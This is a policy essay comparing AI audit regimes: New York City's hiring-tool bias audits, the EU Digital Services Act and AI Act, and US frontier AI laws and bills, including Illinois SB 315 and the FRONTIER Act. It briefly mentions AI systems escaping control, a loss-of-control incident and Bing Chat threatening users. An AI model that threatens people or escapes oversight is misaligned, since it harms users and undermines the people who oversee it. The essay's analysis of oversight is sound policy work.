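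Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision. An employer that has posted no audit may not use such a tool, may believe its tool is exempt, may be waiting for an auditor, may not know about the law, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but can never confirm that it hasn't. Since a missing audit isn't a reliable sign of a bad result, employers don't face the pressure to disclose that Grossman and Milgrom described.

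Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

Before the law took effect, civil society groups warned that the words "substantially assist" would let employers declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the words, and the city did. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) report this in *Auditing Work*, which draws on 46 public comments on the final draft of the city's rules and interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, many of them auditors. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

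### The cost of publishing a bad result

Local Law 144 has no penalty for a low impact ratio, but publishing one can still be expensive. A rejected applicant or the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could use it as evidence in a discrimination case, and publishing gives employers no legal protection. Wright and colleagues calculate that the city's fines could total at most $547,500 a year, and point out that a discrimination case can cost much more. A company's lawyers might therefore reasonably conclude that breaking the city's law is safer than publishing.

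Some employers seem to have withheld audits. Several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to post the results. One employer took down a report that showed impact ratios below 0.8 in two categories, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule.

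Gerchick and colleagues later found a larger set of 116 audits, in 44 reports published between July 2023 and November 2024. The results were less favorable to employers, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is more consistent with the earlier result than it looks, because each audit contains many ratios. If 9 in every 386 ratios are low and spread at random, about 38% of audits with 20 ratios each would include at least one low ratio.

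Quite a few employers published unfavourable figures, which they might have fought harder to avoid if a low ratio had meant failing. This is modest evidence for audits without a pass mark, though nobody knows how many worse results stayed private.

### What the published figures were worth

Many of the published ratios could be badly wrong, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the earlier example, suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected every one, women's selection rate would be 30 out of 150, or 20%, and their impact ratio would be 0.5 instead of 0.75. If the tool advanced all 50, women's selection rate would be 80 out of 150, or about 53%, and men, not women, would have the impact ratio of 0.75.

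Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits, where there was enough data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used test data. In at least one of those, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, which will usually make a tool look fair however biased it is.

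Employers that use the same tool can also pool their data, so the audit on an employer's website may include hardly any of its own applicants. Pooling can hide bias. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. The tool advances 60 white and 40 Black applicants for the first job, and 40 white and 60 Black applicants for the second. For each job, the group advanced less often has an impact ratio of 0.67, but when the two jobs are combined, both groups have a ratio of 1. This may partly explain why hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role, a Stanford finding that Dunham (2026) reported in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

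Some of these faults arose because auditors lacked access to data. The law imposes duties on employers, but the vendors that build the tools often hold the data, and they were reluctant to share it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles. Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the US population is roughly half male and half female.

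Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules also left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", one interviewee said. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent.

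Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective audit regime, but their interviews also pointed to some benefits. Clients who had shared little data sometimes gave the auditor full access once the first results suggested a problem. Several auditors said the process made companies document their systems and discuss them internally, in some cases apparently for the first time. These accounts come from people who sell audits, so they deserve some scepticism.

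### Two complaints in two years

New York City relied on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, but applicants can't complain about a hiring tool they don't know about. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, operators sent 75% of them to the wrong place.

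The department received two complaints in two years, according to a technology vendor's account of the audit, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The department checked 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. The department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

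Employers had little reason to fear the fine. If the city checked 1% of employers each year and noticed one violation in 17, even imposing the full $547,500 would make the expected fine only 0.01 × (1/17) × $547,500, or about $320 a year, surely less than the price of an audit. In practice, the expected fine may have been zero, since Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025.

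New York's law set no standard for audit results, and the regulator barely enforced the duty to publish them. The city is therefore a poor test of what transparency audits can do when companies actually have to publish them.

The department has since committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI conducts Local Law 144 audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.) In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale told clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department across its work, with more money and staff. In the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026*, the council also ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees.

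### What the EU requires

The DSA applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population uses each month. The Commission decides which services qualify and publishes a list, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*. A company can challenge its listing in court, but it can't decide for itself that it is exempt.

Every listed service must assess the systemic risks it creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take measures to reduce them. Article 37 requires an independent organisation to audit the service at least once a year to check whether it has met these and other duties. The auditor needs "a reasonable level of assurance" for its conclusions, according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). In auditing, that means high confidence but not certainty.

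The company chooses and pays the auditor, as in New York, but the DSA has stricter rules on independence. An auditor can't have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

The auditor's overall opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the Commission's rules, a negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative. A company that fails one minor duty therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that fails most of them, so readers need to look at the conclusions on individual duties to tell them apart.

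If the audit opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable, according to Article 37 as quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The company then has one month to say in writing what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any alternative measures. The Commission receives the full audit and the response. The company must also publish both within three months of receiving the audit, though it can remove confidential details.

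These are compliance audits, since the auditor judges whether the company obeyed the law and the Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. But a negative opinion does not automatically lead to a fine, because the Commission has to investigate and prove a violation itself.

### What the EU's audits revealed

The first reports came out in late 2024. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines four of them, including audits of Facebook and Instagram by EY and of TikTok by KPMG. Four reports are too few to show how often auditors gave each opinion across all the listed services. Companies had not published all of the 2026 reports by December.

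However, auditors sometimes fail the companies that pay them, even on important questions. In the 2026 round, Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Pornhub had kept its policy after the first negative rating, even though it risked a very large fine.

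Pornhub made FTI's job easier by openly admitting what it was not doing. Auditors have to work much harder when a company says it has complied. For example, large platforms must offer users a version of their recommendations that is not based on profiling. An auditor can easily confirm that the setting exists, but must test the system to show that the recommendations actually ignore the user's history. *Beyond the Checkbox* favours this kind of algorithmic audit as a way to strengthen compliance.

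Scott and Jahangir's more basic objection is that the risk assessments and audits address only how companies perform against the risks the DSA describes, not whether they are keeping users safe. They also found the documents long, legalistic and often hard to understand. The Commission, for example, was investigating whether X's chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual images of people without their consent. X's risk assessment discussed such images without addressing this main concern. It acknowledged that AI makes them cheaper to produce, but treated this mostly as a problem with content made elsewhere.

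### Did the Commission use the audits?

The Commission has enforced the DSA. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its paid verification badges, its advertising database and researchers' access to data. It later fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. The campaign group CCDH describes the Commission as testing platforms' risk assessments in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026).

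It is unclear how much the audits contributed to any of this. The Commission can demand documents and open investigations whether or not an auditor has found a problem, so a fine is not evidence that an audit helped. In May 2025, the Commission opened a formal investigation into Pornhub's protection of minors. The auditor shared this concern, but either could have reached it alone, because anyone who visited the site could see that it lacked age checks. Audits would be more valuable if they uncovered things the Commission could not see for itself.

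The United Kingdom ties audits more directly to the regulator's work. Its Online Safety Act provides for reports by a "skilled person" to help the regulator, Ofcom, investigate a possible violation or understand a service's risks. Unlike a yearly audit, which may answer many questions the regulator isn't asking, such a report starts with a question the regulator wants answered.

### Who read the reports, and what changed

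| | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which companies are covered | Each employer | The Commission, based on user numbers |
| Standard for the results | None | Compliance with the DSA |
| Where the audit goes | The employer's website | The Commission and the public |
| Response to bad findings | None required | Written response within a month |
| Maximum fine | $1,500 a day per violation, for failing to audit, publish or notify | 6% of worldwide turnover, for violating the DSA |

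New York's law was meant to help job applicants avoid employers with biased tools, but probably few did. The trained students in Wright and colleagues' study often failed to find the required documents after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and none of the reports they found explained enough to guide an applicant's decision. The most attentive readers were academics and civil rights researchers, and even they needed hundreds of hours to collect the reports. Employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

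The EU's reports at least must go to a regulator with the power to act. Outsiders can also find them more easily, because the list of covered services is public and a missing report is obvious. But the documents are hard enough to use that Scott and Jahangir's outlet, Tech Policy Press, built an AI search tool for them, and ordinary platform users probably never see them.

There is little evidence that either regime has made people safer or hiring fairer. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs to comply with the law. That removes any bias in the tool, but the recruiters who replace it may be more or less biased. In the EU, most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, and Snapchat has added risks to its assessment, including the recruitment of children into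 crime. The guidelines probably contributed more to these changes than the audits did. They also give auditors something more specific to check than a general duty to protect minors.

Some of New York's problems came from the lack of penalties for bad results. An employer that finds an impact ratio of 0.5 has no duty to investigate the cause, replace the tool or explain the result, and the auditor has no basis for insisting that it do so. Fear of discrimination lawsuits seems to have encouraged employers to hide results more than to fix their tools.

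A pass mark would have left other problems in place. If the city had banned tools with ratios below 0.8, employers could still have declared themselves exempt, auditors would still have lacked data on race and sex, and the temptation to pick favourable data would have been stronger. The EU avoided the first problem by deciding for itself who is covered, which doesn't depend on how severely it punishes a bad audit. It could also have required a written response to every finding without threatening a fine for the finding.

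The DSA will soon apply this kind of audit to a frontier developer. In August 2026 the Commission listed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so OpenAI will have to commission and publish yearly audits of it. These will cover risks from the publicly available service, such as illegal content and harm to children, but not unreleased models inside the company. The EU's separate rules for general-purpose AI give officials only limited information about those models.

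## What do the new frontier AI laws and bills ask of auditors?

As of December 2026, Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, and the requirement does not take effect until 2028. California and New York require developers to publish information about their safety work but leave audits voluntary. A bill in Congress would go further than any of these laws and override them.

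The three state laws share most of their definitions. As Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, all three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without proper supervision, or a model that escapes control. These laws therefore don't cover biased decisions or ordinary fraud, however common.

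### Disclosure without an audit

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must describe the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess the model, but a developer that used none can say so. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, including violations of the developer's own framework.

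New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It too requires developers to describe any third-party assessment but does not require them to commission one.

The developer that skipped its cyber test and reused an old result would probably violate both laws, because it broke its framework and misled the public about a catastrophic risk. But nobody would have a duty to look for the violation, so the state would most likely find out only if an employee reported it.

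In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The veto fits a pattern that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes, in which the most demanding state bills failed while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

### Illinois adds an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, became law on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and registration and incident reporting begin that year. The framework and audit duties both start on January 1, 2028, according to the enrolled text, which is the version the legislature sent to the governor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same date. Most large developers will already have a framework by then because of SB 53, so their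 first auditors should have something to check.

The auditor must determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the law that covers frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. For each material deviation, the auditor's report must include an explanation, the rationale for it, and any recommendations for improving compliance. In the report, the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, but it does not have to give an assurance level.

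In the skipped-test example, the auditor would report the missing test and the manager's reason for skipping it. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The attorney general could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation.

This arrangement has some weaknesses. The auditor has a right to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, but the law does not mention interviews or access to the company's systems. An auditor with only documents might notice that the test log was missing but not learn why. The developer can also forbid the auditor from copying documents or taking notes.

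State officials receive the same kind of redacted report as the public. If the developer removes a detail as a trade secret, the attorney general may not see it either, although the developer has to describe and justify the redaction.

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the state has no equivalent of the back-checks that exposed false readings in Gujarat.

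### When a company writes its own test

The Illinois audit mostly checks whether a developer kept promises it chose to make. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as risk thresholds, cybersecurity and internal use of models, but the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify any tests.

Suppose developer A promises 20 safety tests before each release and runs 18, while developer B promises five and runs all five. A has to explain two deviations and may have to pay a fine. B gets a clean report, although it ran 13 fewer tests. If B's tests are also easier, the difference in safety could be even larger.

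The audits would show readers that A failed to do two things it had promised, and how each company's controls worked in practice. Readers could also see from B's framework how little B had promised. But the audit would constrain only A, and A could avoid the same problem next year by promising fewer tests. That would be legal, though Illinois requires a developer to publish and justify a material change to its framework within 30 days.

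A minimum requirement would change the result for B. If regulators required at least 12 particular tests, B would have to add any that were missing from its five, and A could not cut its list below 12. But regulators would need to know which tests are worth requiring, and a minimum that only lists subjects to discuss would add little. For example, if a rule says only that every framework must include a threshold for dangerous hacking ability, a developer can set that threshold so high that no model will reach it.

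Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants auditors to check developers against standards the government has set. The group argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government should do this checking itself at first, because there is no private market for it yet.

None of the three state laws requires an adequacy review, which would judge whether the framework itself is good enough. The Illinois auditor's recommendations cover how to comply with the law, not whether the promised tests would detect a dangerous model.

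### What EU officials can demand

The EU's AI Act relies on officials more than on auditors. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice describes how to do this. Developers that follow the code also commit to outside evaluations, except when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when they can't find a qualified evaluator.

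The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents and information from developers. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and possibly its source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

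Developers still write their own frameworks under the code, but the Office can decide that a framework does not satisfy the law, which is a stronger check on a weak framework than anything in Illinois. However, the Office investigates only if it chooses to, whereas an Illinois auditor has to look every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

### State bills about the auditors

Some state bills focus on who may examine developers. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been a voluntary compliance audit. Certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over harm their models caused, and the main consequence of failing would have been losing that protection. Virginia's HB 797 also uses independent verification organisations (IVOs).

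California's AB 1405 would regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Auditors would have to enrol with a state agency, and people could report an auditor's misconduct to it. This would make bad auditors easier to spot, but it would not give auditors any right of access.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The main federal proposal combines an Illinois-style audit with licensed IVOs. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House on July 23, with Democrat Lori Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one below.

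The lowest tier covers **every frontier developer**, meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model, including the results of any catastrophic risk assessments and how much any third party took part. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Unlike the state laws, the bill counts loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack that escaped reporting in California.

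**Large developers.** The second tier applies to developers that have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. They must register, publish and follow a framework, send officials quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and commission a compliance audit every year. The audit resembles the one in Illinois, but the auditor has an explicit right of access to personnel, records and systems.

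The penalties are also much higher, at up to $1 million per violation per day. If a court decided that the skipped test was a violation lasting 90 days, the developer could owe $90 million. If an auditor had a 25% chance of finding the violation, the expected fine would be up to $22.5 million, more than the $10 million the company gained from its shortcut in the earlier example. In Illinois, with the same auditor, the expected fine for a first violation would be at most $250,000.

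An official with the new title of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them every year. This could fix much of the problem of developers writing their own criteria, but the clause requiring developers to write a framework does not mention the minimum requirements. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* nonetheless describes frameworks as "conforming to the Sec. 3 minimum requirements". The auditor checks compliance only with the developer's framework, so unless Congress or the regulations tie frameworks to the minimum requirements, a developer could break one and still pass its audit.

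**Very large developers.** The third tier begins at revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. These developers must also hire a licensed IVO to assess whether their frameworks and precautions are adequate, for internal models as well as released ones. The IVO reports at least every six months, and sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer has no chance to negotiate over a draft that officials have not seen. Then:

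1. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it will carry out the recommended fixes.
2. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether those steps are enough.
3. By day 30, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report.

The public would learn about the problem but might not learn whether the developer had fixed it, because the bill doesn't require anyone to publish the IVO's second opinion. Officials who think a redaction goes too far can have the Under Secretary review it.

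This is the only one of these US instruments that requires an outsider to judge a developer's precautions against a standard the developer did not write. But the standard is loose, because precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model produces $50 billion of benefits a year and has a 1% annual chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, so the model would seem to pass, even though most people would probably want its developer to reduce the risk. Two competent IVOs could also give very different estimates of the chance of that damage.

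A bad assessment does not lead directly to a fine. The bill penalises a developer that refuses access, fails to respond or misrepresents what it is doing, but has no express penalty for inadequate precautions or for declining a recommended fix. The Under Secretary may be able to require corrective action through regulations. Otherwise, the main consequence is publicity unless the risk becomes imminent. The IVO must then refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

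The bill is tougher on the IVO, which can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate precautions. It can keep the licence if it had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the IVO a good reason to report problems in writing. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only over death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

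The revenue thresholds leave a potentially important gap. A well-funded company with almost no revenue that trains a frontier model for its own research would escape both the Illinois audits and those in the FRONTIER Act. If it never deployed the model, it would not have to publish a transparency report either. The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if dangerous models become much cheaper to train.

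### Emergency orders and state law

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including one its developer uses only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if there were no time. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

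A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. The developer could challenge the order in court, but judges could overturn it only on limited grounds, such as that it was arbitrary or unlawful. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

These powers also protect developers to some extent, because the bill makes this process the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

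States would lose most of their power over frontier safety in exchange for federal rules. The bill would stop them from adopting or enforcing new substantive duties for developers on catastrophic risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the bill's targets. The clause could also affect newer proposals, such as California's Assure Act of December 2026. States could still protect children, enforce general laws, and regulate how other businesses use AI. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue developers for violations.

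Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the bill's June discussion draft would have overridden state laws for only three years. The introduced version sets no time limit on preemption and does not delay its start, but it would give developers at least a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. California's framework duty could therefore end a year before the federal one began. Very large developers would have a year from the first IVO licence to hire an IVO, so those assessments could start even later.

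### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic told Politico that the draft represented the proposals in its Advanced AI Framework, released in June (Anthropic, 2026).

The draft would have independent evaluators periodically assess developers and their frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

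The draft resembles the FRONTIER Act up to this point, but its evaluators would need no licence. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves, and that Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic's policy paper *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for governments and industry to develop qualified evaluators by "setting standards for them", so the draft seems weaker than the company's stated position.

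The draft also makes it harder to stop a model. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The court would not defer to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

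Requiring court approval would make it harder for an administration to use safety as an excuse to punish a company it disliked. But a court case can take too long in a fast-moving emergency. The FRONTIER Act lets officials act first, and guards against abuse with short time limits, written reasons and later review.

Hashim criticizes the draft but says it improves on the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. These improvements are mostly in what developers must do, and they don't solve the problem of weak evaluators.

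### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | What outsiders examine | Criteria | Access | Who receives the findings | What the public sees | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE | Nothing compulsory | Developer's own framework | Whatever the developer allows | No required audit report; states get incident reports and risk summaries | Frameworks and transparency reports | Fines if the state discovers a violation |
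| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance and internal controls, yearly | The law's framework and reporting duties; developer's own framework | Necessary materials | Developer; state officials get a redacted copy | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Explanation of each material deviation; fine up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Documents and, if necessary, the model | Legal duties, with a voluntary code | Information on request; possible access to source code | AI Office | Little of the evidence | Required fixes, restrictions, withdrawal or fines |
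| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Compliance and internal controls, yearly | Developer's own framework | Records, staff and systems | Developer and federal officials; participating states | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Fine up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Adequacy of precautions, at least every six months | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Records, staff and systems | Developer and Under Secretary simultaneously | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Written response; emergency order if the risk is imminent |
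| Anthropic's proposals | Developer and its frontier models, periodically | No government standards in the draft bill | "Sufficient" access to models, in the policy paper | Commerce, if a risk is imminent | Evaluator's review, in the policy paper | Commerce can ask a court to block the model |

SB 53 and RAISE are disclosure laws, and neither creates any audit. The EU's system is the closest to government inspection and has strong enforcement.

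The audit Illinois requires is a compliance audit, because the auditor gives a conclusion and the state can fine the developer for violations. But it would work much like a transparency audit, because developers write most of the criteria and the report explains deviations instead of only counting them. The FRONTIER Act's second tier is closer to a compliance audit because its daily fines are large enough to matter.

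Its third tier is in some ways closer to a transparency audit, though it looks like the strictest of all. The IVO makes a harder judgement than the compliance auditor, but an unfavourable judgement brings the developer no automatic penalty. This could be a reasonable design while nobody knows how to measure adequacy well. Anthropic's evaluators would be even closer to transparency auditors, with weaker guarantees that their reports were good.

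### Which of these might take effect

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Separate negotiations in the Senate had also stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce the bill unless both chambers pass it before then.

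The November midterm elections may have changed its prospects. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the results won't end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Anthropic's draft is changing too. Hashim reports that after safety advocates attacked it, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, which he called "not precise enough". EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said in December that some congressional offices had asked for the text. He also said that he had not read it and that the team had gone beyond its intended task.

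More states may act before Congress does. Massachusetts legislators were negotiating a final version of a frontier AI bill in September, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic supported the bill, while OpenAI objected to its AI provisions and suggested a requirement like the one in Illinois instead. OpenAI will soon have to pay for an audit in Illinois but apparently finds that requirement tolerable, perhaps because it will write many of the standards it is audited against.

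## Should audits inform before they enforce?

Most people in this debate now want outsiders to audit frontier developers. They disagree about whether bad findings should lead to penalties from the start, or only after a period in which auditors just report what they find.

### The evidence dilemma

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for gathering evidence first. Governor Newsom requested the report in the month he vetoed SB 1047. It starts from the "evidence dilemma", which it took from an international scientific report on AI safety. Policymakers who act early may write bad rules, but if they wait, a sudden jump in what models can do may make harm impossible to prevent.

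Bommasani and colleagues would ease the dilemma by making companies and outsiders produce evidence now, through disclosure, third-party assessment and incident reporting. The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote applies this reasoning to SB 53 and says the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". (Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who worked on both reports, has since joined Anthropic.)

Suppose a regulator has to choose between two safety standards for the next five years. The right one would prevent ten serious incidents a year and the wrong one only two, and today the regulator has an even chance of picking the right one. If it chooses now and can't change its mind, it will prevent six incidents a year on average, or 30 in total. If it first spends a year on transparency audits that raise its chance of choosing correctly to 90%, it will prevent none that year but an average of 9.2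 a year for the remaining four, or about 37 in total. Waiting is better in this example as long as the audits take less than about 21 months.

Suppose the regulator can adopt a standard today and replace it after a year. If it learns as much in that year as it would have from transparency audits, it prevents about 43 incidents, more than under either of the other plans. If penalties make companies so guarded that it learns nothing, it prevents 30, as before. This plan beats waiting only if the regulator learns enough to have at least about a 71% chance of choosing correctly.

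So the case for waiting depends on whether a bad standard is hard to remove, how quickly regulators learn from audits, and whether penalties make companies less open. The example leaves out incidents so severe that an average is a poor guide.

Early choices tend to last. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the internet, whose designers wrote the first protocols for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the machines online, and within a day it had compromised 5% to 10% of them. Policymakers dealt with the incident but did not fix the underlying weaknesses, which persisted after the internet became commercial. The lasting mistake was too little security, so this example also counts against waiting.

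A law can make its own standards easier to correct. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes federal safety standards that a regulator would review periodically, under a regime that would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Technical requirements could change, but the public's margin of safety could never fall below the level of the previous cycle. The regulator could therefore replace a useless standard fairly easily but would find it much harder to loosen one that was too strict.

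### What could early audits teach a regulator?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) separate substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

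Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules, including compulsory risk assessments by independent third parties, who would report on their access, methods and findings. These assessments are close to transparency audits. Casper and colleagues therefore object to delay, and could accept a staged regime as long as its first stage was compulsory and began now.

They also warn that evidence is biased towards whatever is easy to measure and whatever companies choose to release. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A compulsory audit could correct the bias caused by selective release, but it would do less about the bias towards what is easy to measure, since auditors also find it easier to count refusals than to judge how a model will affect society.

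Tax authorities offer a precedent for auditing to learn. From the 1960s to the 1980s, and again since the 2001 tax year, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has audited random samples of tax returns. If it audited only suspicious returns, it would not know how much other taxpayers were hiding and might never notice a new kind of evasion. The random audits showed that Americans misreport about 1% of their wages, which employers also report to the IRS, but about 55% of income for which the IRS gets little or no information from third parties. The IRS uses the results to choose which returns to audit in later years.

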